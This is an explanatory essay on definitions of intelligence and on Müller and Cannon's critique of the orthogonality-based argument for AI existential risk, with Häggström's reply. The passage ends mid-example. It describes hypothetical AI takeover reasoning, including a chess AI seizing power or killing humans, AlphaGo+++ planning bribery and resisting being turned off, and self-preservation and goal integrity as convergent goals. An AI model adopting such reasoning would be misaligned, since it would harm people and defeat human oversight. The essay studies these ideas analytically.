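# Is all intelligence instrumental, and does any cognitive skill serve no goal?

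## What do "instrumental" and "general" intelligence mean?

Intelligence is a loose name for mental abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Psychologists have tried to define it for more than a century without agreeing on a wording. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) cite a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), one of the more widely accepted views is that an agent, meaning anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals. Philosophers call this instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goal an agent has.

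The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this leaves out the ability to reflect on one's goals and perhaps change them, which they consider part of general intelligence of the human kind. They hold that a standard argument for existential risk from AI (a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) fails because it conflates instrumental and general intelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that it makes sense to count all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. Who is right depends a good deal on what the words mean, and "general" in particular has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

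### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a completed tax return, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake. People complete one to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they do care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws the same distinction in terms of value, describing instrumental goals as valuable for what they achieve and terminal goals (another name for final goals) as intrinsically valuable.

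The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom points out that a machine might place no final value on survival and still have a reason to stay in existence, because it can do more to achieve its goal if it continues to exist. An observer who saw the machine protect itself could not tell from that alone whether survival was a final or an instrumental goal.

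Agents change their instrumental goals all the time. If the 8:15 train is cancelled, a commuter drops the goal of catching it but keeps the goal of getting to work. Häggström calls the choice of good instrumental goals "a hallmark of intelligence". Changing a final goal is different, because the agent has no further goal by which to judge which replacement would be better. The distinction is hard to apply neatly to people. Bostrom remarks that they often do not know precisely what their final goals are, and Häggström leaves open whether they have any.

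### Expected utility

Müller and Cannon place instrumental intelligence in the tradition of classical decision theory, which has an exact rule for choosing means. According to the theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

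Suppose someone leaving the house is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 6 whatever the weather, since they will stay dry but have to carry it all day. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. The chance of rain is 0.3.

- Carry the umbrella: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6
- Leave it at home: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Leaving the umbrella scores higher than carrying it, 7 to 6. Carrying it becomes the better choice if the chance of rain rises above 0.4, or if the person minds the nuisance less and values carrying it at 8.

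Those two ways of changing the answer differ because a weather forecast can show that 0.3 was the wrong probability, but nothing in the calculation can show that 6 was the wrong utility, since the rule takes utilities as given. Someone who says 6 and someone who says 8 want slightly different things, and both can be perfectly rational about getting them.

The theory is normative. As Müller and Cannon note, it sets out how people should decide, which is often not how they do decide. Under the theory, whether a decision is right depends on what the agent had reason to expect. If it rains after all, the person without an umbrella ends up with 0, but leaving it behind was still the right choice given the information they had.

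### Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

The best-known definition in this tradition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. Most involved adapting, profiting from experience or succeeding, and Legg and Hutter reasoned that success implies a goal. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever these are, across "a wide range of environments".

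Not every definition Legg and Hutter considered mentions goals. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a very general capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter replied that these abilities all help people achieve goals, so their own definition already covers them. That seems true, but showing that the abilities are useful doesn't establish that usefulness is what makes them intelligence.

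Other writers define intelligence in nearly the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose 2019 book Müller and Cannon quote, calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", meaning skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He distinguishes it from rationality, a term some philosophers use in a more demanding sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday, and thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says such a man could still be extremely intelligent, because he might be excellent at getting what he wants. Müller (2023), in *Philosophy of AI*, describes Legg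 and Hutter's notion as both instrumental and normative, and ties it to the same rule of maximising expected utility.

Legg and Hutter went on to turn their sentence into a formula:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**, summing over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
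- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and returns probabilities for what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
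- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

An agent scores well by collecting reward in many environments, especially simple ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high V in chess but almost zero elsewhere, so its Υ is tiny. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher. No program can compute K in general, so any practical test could only approximate Υ.

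Critics have objected to the weights given to different environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the preference for simple ones. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, so a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. Legg and Hutter had argued that the difference is small for reasonable machines. Both objections concern how to weight environments and do not challenge the link between intelligence and goals.

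That link is easy to miss in the formula because no symbol stands for a goal. The goal is instead part of the environment, μ. Each environment gives out reward by its own rule, and the agent's aim is to collect as much as it can. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed, and wins money for a correct guess. The best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the player were paid for wrong guesses instead, the best policy would be always to guess zero (or always two), which is wrong three times out of four. The coins are the same, but in Legg and Hutter's terms this is a different environment because the rule for reward has changed.

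So every environment in the sum has a goal, and an ability can raise an agent's score only by raising its expected reward in at least one of them. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that worked out the whole structure of that environment would earn no more there than one that did nothing. Its understanding would raise its score only if it helped to earn reward in some other environment.

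The formula cannot show that all intelligence serves goals, because Legg and Hutter built goals into it. They wrote that an agent with no objective could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They were interested in the concrete kind, so they set this possibility aside without arguing that it was incoherent.

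### Three things called general intelligence

In its plainest sense, general intelligence is cognitive ability across all or most domains, rather than skill at one thing. Writers on AI and psychology also use the phrase in at least three more specific senses.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and general intelligence as the same capacity over a broad range of goals and environments. A chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car cannot play chess. Humans are more general than either, though most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any single number could rank all agents from less to more intelligent, because there are so many possible goals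 and environments and no natural way to weigh one against another.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels of generality proposed by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. An agent at the second level has mastered a family of related tasks, such as board games, and one at the fifth can do the whole range of human cognitive work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is not general, and that people believe it is general partly because the belief flatters them.

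Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree sharply with Legg and Hutter about whether one number can capture intelligence, but they agree that intelligence is about reaching goals. Breadth is instrumental either way. An agent that can find good means to a thousand goals has much more of the ability illustrated by the umbrella example, but not a new kind of ability.

**The factor g.** Psychologists usually use "general intelligence" in a statistical sense. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even tests that seem unrelated, such as vocabulary and mental rotation. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Statisticians can extract a single factor, g, from this pattern, and it typically accounts for 35 to 50 percent of the variation in scores on a set of tests. Researchers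 disagree about what produces g. Some suspect a common cause, such as the speed at which the brain processes information, while others think many separate abilities support one another. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, who did much to defend g, insisted that it describes how scores vary between people and is not a mental process, so nobody could find it by studying one person.

Researchers have found the same pattern in language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. A study by David Ilić and Gignac, summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found that one factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in test results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard test sets). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports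 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of knowledge. The size of the factor depends on which tests are used. Some of it may also reflect model size, since the largest factor in an earlier study of 29 models had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

A high g predicts good scores on many tests. It doesn't show what the person or model uses the underlying abilities for, or whether they can question their own aims, so none of this bears on whether intelligence is instrumental.

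**Reflection on goals.** Müller and Cannon have in mind the ability to step back from a goal and assess it. They say that a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about that goal and revise it. In the umbrella case, an agent with more breadth would also make good decisions about trains and tax returns, while an agent able to reflect on its goals could question whether it should care so much about an unencumbered walk, and so whether the 10 and the 6 were the right numbers.

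Two recent papers on the shortcomings of AI list something close to this as a cognitive capability. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the ability to generate and refine goals, as opposed to carrying out instructions. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) includes "goal restructuring", which covers adjusting and abandoning goals. It describes animals and people reordering their goals in response to risk, scarce resources and the probability of reward. Much of this is replacing one instrumental goal with a better one, as the commuter does when the train fails to run. Either capability would support Müller and Cannon's argument only if it included reflection on *final* goals.

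It is also the only one of the three ideas on which they and Häggström disagree. Häggström accepts that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be able to reflect on its final goals, but he denies that such reflection has to be anything more than another use of instrumental intelligence.

### Newer definitions have not settled it

The field has still not agreed on a definition of intelligence that settles the question. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six rival accounts, from IQ test scores to learning efficiency, and finds that none is widely accepted.

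The rival definitions differ most in the role they give to goals. Rolf Pfister (2025), in *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to create new skills that achieve goals under conditions the agent has not met before. An AI system's goals come from the people who build it, so his definition does not cover assessing them. Chen starts from the ability to predict, finds that this does not explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour, and adds the ability to benefit from them, which brings back something very like a goal. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) instead objects that Legg and Hutter's definition captures goal-directed decision-making in particular, and proposes one that abstracts from specific goals and is based on a property of analogy.

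Chen applies a point from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to the choice between such proposals. When a scientist replaces a vague everyday word with an exact one, the replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but it makes little sense to call it right or wrong. If so, a definition can't settle Häggström's dispute with Müller and Cannon, since either side could define "intelligence" to include or exclude reflection on goals. The substantive question is whether reflecting on goals always amounts to serving some goal.

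### Superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence matters for the argument about existential risk. In his 2014 book, he defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition specifies the breadth and level of performance but leaves open how the system works and whether it has conscious experiences.

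The orthogonality thesis, from the 2012 paper, holds that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom's examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible in principle, not that they are all equally likely or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they intended.

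Bostrom defines "intelligence" in the thesis as the capacity for instrumental reasoning. But his definition of superintelligence covers nearly every domain in which humans think, and humans also think about what goals to have.

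## What did Müller and Cannon argue?

The standard argument for existential risk from AI combines Bostrom's two ideas, superintelligence and orthogonality. Müller and Cannon reconstruct it in three lines:

- **Premise 1, the singularity claim.** Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- **Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis.** An agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goals.
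- **Conclusion.** Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

"The singularity" is a common name for the point at which superintelligent AI arrives. Müller and Cannon trace the singularity claim to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

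The orthogonality thesis holds that a superintelligence can have more or less any goal, so it need not be ethical. If this is true, its goal may put it at odds with people, who would then be unable to stop it. Losing control of the machine would be much less alarming if high intelligence always brought good goals with it.

Müller later answered questions about the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, under the name VCM. In *All of VCM's Comments + Replies*, he confirmed that the singularity claim means AI would definitely be out of human control, but conceded that the argument might not need a claim that strong.

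### One word, two meanings

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Some arguments look valid only because a word changes its meaning between premises. For example, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises are true if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second, but then the conclusion does not follow.

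Müller and Cannon find the same fault in the argument for existential risk. They label the two senses of "intelligence" with indices, g for general and i for instrumental:

- **Premise 1\*.** Superintelligent(g) AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- **Premise 2\*.** Any level of intelligence(i) can go with any goals.
- **Conclusion\*.** Superintelligent(g,i) AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

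Müller and Cannon read the singularity claim in the general sense because Bostrom explains superintelligence as more of the intelligence humans have. They read the orthogonality thesis in the instrumental sense, following Bostrom's definition. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the thesis and agrees that it presupposes an instrumental notion of intelligence.

On the instrumental view, an agent receives its goal from outside and keeps that goal however good it becomes at reaching it. Müller and Cannon mention AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward its designers specify and cannot revise that reward. They also cite O. B. Vassend, who is puzzled that writers on decision theory have neglected the possibility of updating a utility function. In the umbrella example, someone who learns something new would normally revise the 0.3 chance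 of rain. According to Vassend, they could keep the 0.3 and revise the utility of 6 instead without breaking any rule of the formal theory.

With the indices in place, Müller and Cannon think both premises are true. Their complaint is that the two don't combine, because they are about different things. Using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would make the argument valid, but they think it would also make one of the premises false. Either way, the argument is not sound. They summarise the problem in a small table:

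| | Orthogonality thesis | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

The question marks are Müller and Cannon's own. Müller (2022) kept them in the slides for a talk, *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*. On LessWrong, VCM was firmer, calling both pairings inconsistent and adding that anyone defending the standard argument has to show that one of them is consistent.

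Müller and Cannon consider the reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a system with general intelligence also has the instrumental kind. They call this a plausible way to understand the terms but don't think it helps, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of general intelligence, while a system would need all of it to be superintelligent in the sense of the singularity claim. A defender could answer that the instrumental part might be dangerous enough on its own.

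VCM also gave a more formal version of the argument. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control *and* can have any goals, there is existential risk. There is such a prospect, so there is existential risk. This version is valid because the same system has to meet both conditions. But it is doubtful whether any system could meet them, since it would have to be general enough to threaten humanity and still never reconsider its goal on reflection. This objection is clearer than the charge of ambiguity, and Müller and Cannon's two attempts to repair the argument are in effect attempts to describe such a system.

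### General intelligence in both premises

One repair is to read the orthogonality thesis as a claim about general intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that people can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and revise them. People often do this when two goals conflict and they must decide which matters more. They can even contemplate changes that would leave them with quite different goals. Standard accounts of moral responsibility require a similar ability, since they hold people responsible for an action only if they could respond to reasons for and against it, including moral reasons.

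A superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, so Müller and Cannon expect it to be able to do this too. They list four ways to resist that conclusion:

- Intelligent agents are unable to reflect on their goals.
- They are able to, but would not do it.
- They would reflect, but never revise a goal as a result.
- They would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon answer all four by observing that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This is true, but Bostrom claims only that a highly intelligent agent with a bizarre final goal is possible, and the fact that some intelligent agents revise their goals doesn't show that all of them must. Still, a defender of orthogonality should explain why a mind so much better than ours would leave its goal unchanged. Müller and Cannon ask for "very substantial new arguments"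 on this point.

Some of the human examples may also involve only instrumental goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. Someone choosing between two conflicting goals may be asking which of them better serves a third. Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's phrase "final goals", but mostly write "goals" when they describe human reflection.

They also take the orthogonality thesis to be stronger than Bostrom's statement of it, reading it as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. VCM's example on LessWrong was that a world with a lot of pleasure is intuitively better than a world with a lot of pain. He wrote that "on our interpretation" the thesis implies that one cannot even consider this. Dung thinks this is a misunderstanding. He takes the idea behind the thesis to be that a superintelligence might not *want* to reflect on its final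 goals, though he accepts that it probably could. If Dung is right, the ability to reflect doesn't by itself undermine orthogonality. Müller and Cannon would have to show that a superintelligence would use that ability and change its goal as a result.

### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The other way to repair the argument is to read the singularity claim as being about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon grant, with some hesitation, that a superintelligence of this kind is possible. To be so good at finding means to its goals, it would seem to need to understand the world, including other agents, their intentions and their ethical reflections. They doubt that such a system would pose an existential risk.

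Their examples are programs that play games. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero play Go better than any human, so they are superintelligent within that game, yet nobody thinks they might wipe out humanity. A chess program has no information about anything outside its digital board, not even what the pieces look like. Müller and Cannon ask how a system like that could ever "step out" and become dangerous.

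Müller and Cannon put this in terms of frames. A frame is the set of things an agent treats as relevant to the problem it is solving. The term comes from the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a situation. A person playing chess can widen the frame. For example, an adult playing a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves and let the child win, or may stop playing to deal with something more important. They consider this ability an important feature of general intelligence, and compare a foot soldier who works within one frame with a general who has to move between many.

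Stories about existential risk involve a similar move. Müller and Cannon discuss one by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a computer's goal is to maximise its chess performance. After improving itself a good deal, it works out that it could do better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and guaranteed survival. It might then study its opponents' psychology, and eventually conclude that the safest course is to divert all energy to itself or kill all humans. The computer becomes a threat only once it considers things beyond the game.

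This leads to their dilemma. A system that stays inside its frame is not an existential risk. One that can leave its frame has something that looks like general intelligence, and they see no reason why it couldn't also reflect on its goals. If it can recognise that electricity is relevant to chess, they argue, it could also recognise that it is relevant to ask whether chess matters.

Müller wrote that a system needs a fairly high degree of generality to pose an existential risk, but that this much generality would rule out orthogonality.

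The dilemma depends on treating two abilities as one. Omohundro's computer looks beyond the chessboard because electricity will help it play chess. This is a new means to the same end, and Müller and Cannon themselves describe it as reconsidering "instrumental action". Asking whether chess is worth playing would be a further step. They may be right that any system capable of the first step could also take the second, but they pose this as a question and don't argue for it.

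Müller and Cannon also don't define instrumental intelligence in enough detail. Müller admitted that they had left it "somewhat under-defined", describing it roughly as asking what one would do with a given utility function. He doubted that imagining oneself in the machine's place shows what a real machine would do, and thought that people who use this picture of AI should explain it more fully.

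### AlphaGo+++

To illustrate the dilemma, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo with instrumental superintelligence. They list fourteen thoughts it might have. According to the standard argument as they understand it, four of these are accessible to the system:

1. It can win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money.
2. It can't win if someone turns it off.
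3. Its chances of achieving its goals improve the more it dominates the world.
4. It should kill all humans, since this would make winning more likely.

The other ten are not:

5. Superior play is a more honourable way to win than bribery.
6. It is responsible for what it does.
7. Dominating the world would involve suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate rights.
8. Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
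9. It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal.
10. Stabbing the human would hurt them, so it should avoid this, other things being equal.
11. Some things matter more than whether it wins at Go.
12. It is better to have consistent goals than inconsistent ones.
13. Some goals are better than others.
14. As much overall utility as possible is better than as little as possible.

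Müller and Cannon object that the line between the two groups seems arbitrary. They argue that a system clever enough to plan a bank robbery and the extinction of humanity would surely be clever enough to notice that some things matter more than a board game.

The ten thoughts that the paper places outside instrumental intelligence are of several kinds. Some are partly factual, such as the thoughts that stabbing people hurts them and that world domination involves suppressing others. A system that didn't know these things would be bad at predicting how people would react to its plans, so a defender of the standard argument has good reason to accept that it would know them. The thought about consistent goals could even be instrumental, since an agent with inconsistent goals may undo its own work. The orthogonality thesis is really tested by thoughts that rank one goal above another and thoughts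 about what the system ought to do.

Müller and Cannon also don't cite anyone who has drawn the line here. The line is their own account of what the standard argument implies, and it depends on their strong reading of the orthogonality thesis. They don't define "accessible" either. Häggström's answer to the list relies on that missing definition, and he distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true.

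After the list, Müller and Cannon concede that there may be a continuum of notions of intelligence, from strictly instrumental ones, through some that allow a little widening of the frame, to unlimited consideration of goals. They add that engineers might find a "middle way", but don't pursue the idea. It matters for their conclusion because a system at the right point on the continuum could look well beyond the Go board for ways to win without ever questioning whether to win, which is the kind of system the standard argument requires. Müller and Cannon say they don't think there is such a notion of intelligence, but the continuum seems to leave room for one.

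### Two assumptions that might rescue the argument

Müller and Cannon then ask whether an extra premise could save the argument, and consider two candidates.

**Relativism about goals** is the view that any goal is as good as any other, whether it is to make as many paperclips as possible or as few as possible. If this is right, a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals because there would be nothing to find out, and people who think they are reflecting on theirs are mistaken. Müller and Cannon see why someone with an instrumental view of intelligence might believe this. If a utility function is the only standard for judging anything, an agent could judge one utility function better than another only by appealing to a superior goal.

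This assumption would save the orthogonality thesis even for general intelligence, but Müller and Cannon think it has a serious drawback. People who warn of existential risk would have to say that extinction is a "risk" by their own ethical standards, that it may be a good outcome by someone else's, and that the two sides can't discuss who is right. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on this assumption should state and defend it, and that nobody has. Häggström calls the position they describe "a pretty bad straw man". He is sceptical of objective moral truths, yet says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

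Müller and Cannon mention in passing that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome. They don't advocate this view, but they think a superintelligence might adopt it, perhaps without harming anyone. So even if a superintelligence reflected on ethics and acted on its conclusions, humanity might not survive. They add that it would be odd to still call extinction a "risk" in that case.

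Alternatively, a superintelligence might realise that it should pursue a different goal but keep pursuing its current one anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and stronger motivation to act on it, and Hume denied this. Bostrom says that Hume's view can support the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it.

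Müller and Cannon think this assumption would need a good deal of support. They ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, whether a superintelligent AI could have no motivation, and whether an AI without motivation would be an existential risk. The last two questions don't address the assumption, because an AI with no *moral* motivation could still have plenty of other motivation. A paperclip maximiser, for example, is dangerous because it is so strongly motivated to make paperclips.

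They also say that someone who adds this premise no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. Dung, by contrast, thinks the thesis already allows for a superintelligence that answers questions about what it ought to do better than anyone else, and even writes ethics papers, while caring only about paperclips. If so, the thesis includes the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation, and a defender doesn't have to add it as a separate premise.

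### Häggström's summary of the paper

Häggström summarizes Müller and Cannon's position as three claims. The first is that general intelligence includes cognitive skills that do not qualify as instrumental intelligence. The second is that these skills are "detrimental to the agent's ability to achieve its goals". The third is that this undermines the argument for existential risk and stops the AI from turning the world into paperclips, or causing whatever other destruction its goal would lead to. Much of the later dispute is about this summary, so it is worth comparing with what they wrote.

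It is fair to read Müller and Cannon as claiming that general intelligence includes non-instrumental skills. They call the ability to reflect on goals a defining feature of general intelligence, and they contrast it with finding ways to reach a given goal. In his talk, Müller says that general intelligence involves defining problems as well as solving them. For example, a chess player solves a problem by looking for a good move, and defines one by asking whether to try to win at all.

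Müller and Cannon never say outright that these skills hinder the agent. That is Häggström's reading, and it is natural if we judge the agent by its original goal, since a paperclip maximiser that takes up another cause will usually make fewer paperclips. The adult who lets the child win also does worse at winning. But much of what Müller and Cannon write suggests that the wider skills are useful. They argue that a system unable to move between frames would be too limited to threaten humanity, and their general may give up a battle to win the war. Müller also discusses the ability to reflect on goals under the heading "What makes us so successful?"

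Müller and Cannon conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from AI. They say a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and possibly revise them, but they don't claim that this would stop an AI from destroying the world. VCM wrote on LessWrong, "We do not say that there is no XRisk or no XRisk from AI." They end the paper by warning that they may be wrong and that the subject is worth investigating because so much is at stake. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They say this could perhaps be a catastrophic risk, a category that includes large and lasting damage short of human extinction.

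### What the authors assume about reflection

Readers on LessWrong pressed Müller on what would happen once a superintelligence began to reflect on its goals. Müller, posting as VCM, replied that "one might say we assume" the results would not be random. A commenter called TAG pointed out that non-random results could still be dangerous. Reflective AIs might consistently conclude that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them, which would increase the risk. Müller and Cannon's objection would be more reassuring if they could show that reflection leads towards goals compatible with human survival. Müller left open whether an AI's reflection would resemble human moral thinking, and suggested that the standard argument may contain an assumption about the nature of morality that he and Cannon had not discussed.

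He also acknowledged that they had no theory of goals or of how goals relate to one another. Müller partly developed one in his talk the following year, where he defined a real goal as something that has subjective value for the agent and that the agent aims for and is aware of. A chess computer selecting a move has only an "as-if" goal, a target that someone else set for it. His definition would rule out many of the agents that Legg and Hutter's definition covers, since their formula requires only that an agent collects reward.

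However, the paper doesn't explain how an agent could assess its real goals. In reply to a reader who suggested that goals might form a hierarchy, Müller wondered whether some "immovable goal or goals" would have to stay in place for an agent to judge anything. He said that he and Cannon had no answer. If an agent does need such a goal, reflecting on its other goals would serve that one, so their main example of a non-instrumental skill would be instrumental.

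## Why does Häggström hold that all intelligence is instrumental?

Häggström's reply, a draft from September 2021, centers on the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and wants nothing else for its own sake. He asks what it would do if something made it wonder whether paperclips were worth making. He holds that it could think the matter through, and in unusual circumstances even change its goal, using only instrumental intelligence. If so, both premises of the standard argument could be about instrumental intelligence, and the charge of ambiguity would fail.

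### Would a superintelligence reflect on its goals?

Müller and Cannon list four ways to deny that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals and act on the result. Häggström rejects the first, that it would be unable to reflect, because people can and a superintelligence by definition exceeds them. This is a large concession to Müller and Cannon, who thought the standard argument needed an AI that couldn't reflect on its goals. They still disagree about what would happen when a superintelligence did reflect.

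He also rules out an AI that revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. In AI research, he says, a system's goal is what it acts to achieve. By this definition, a smoker who resolves to quit but keeps smoking hasn't changed goals yet, and so isn't a counterexample. The definition is narrower than the everyday idea of a goal, but it is reasonable for predicting what a machine will do, which is what the danger depends on.

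Whether a superintelligence would reflect on its goals depends on the kind of goal. Häggström thinks it would almost certainly reflect on its instrumental goals. He relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, that sufficiently intelligent agents would adopt some of the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources, whatever their final goals. Many other instrumental goals depend on the agent's final goal and circumstances, so it would have even more to reflect on.

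He is much less sure about final goals. People seem to find it useful to step back now and then and look at their lives from outside, and they do this more than animals with lesser cognitive abilities. "Extrapolating wildly", he says, one might expect a superintelligence to do it even more. But he leaves the question open and adds that the answer may depend on the AI's design.

The remaining possibility is that a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal but not revise it. Häggström thinks this would usually happen.

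### Goal integrity

Suppose the paperclip maximizer is considering whether to switch its goal to ecosystem preservation. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. It therefore considers whether keeping its present goal or switching would produce more paperclips. In most situations keeping the goal would produce more, so it doesn't switch.

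The AI makes the same calculation as in the umbrella example, except that its options are now goals. It can be wrong about how many paperclips each option would yield, but the calculation can't show that it was wrong to count paperclips. An agent that chooses this way has an instrumental reason to keep its final goal unchanged, which writers on AI risk call goal integrity. Dung defends the orthogonality thesis with the same reasoning.

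In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that a rational agent doesn't have to protect its goals, because it can abandon one without being instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have. Once the maximizer has given up its paperclip goal, it isn't neglecting any goal it still has by not making paperclips. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely.

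The objection is weaker against Häggström's example than against goal integrity in general. His AI picks whichever option it expects to yield the most paperclips, and it chooses while its goal is still to make paperclips. Rewriting that goal is one of the options, and usually a bad one. The timing problem matters more for agents that don't maximize anything, and for goals that change without the agent choosing to change them.

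The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond paperclips, see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental measure, and switch. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it came across a worthier goal, and then pursuing that one.

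The answer is consistent, but it makes his claim very hard to test. Whenever an AI changed its final goal on reflection, one could say that it had had a more complicated goal all along. Häggström admits later in the paper that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind. That assumption is part of the theory he is defending, a combination of the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses that he calls Omohundro-Bostrom theory. The assumption would be false if, for example, there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström had already described the theory as tentative and in need of further scrutiny, though also as the only framework available for predicting what advanced AI would want.

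### The Mount Kebnekaise example

Goal integrity is a strong tendency and not a law. Häggström describes a case in which the maximizer would give up its goal. An even more intelligent and powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps it. The kidnapper can read the maximizer's source code and see what its final goal is, so pretending to cooperate won't work. It then gives the maximizer a choice:

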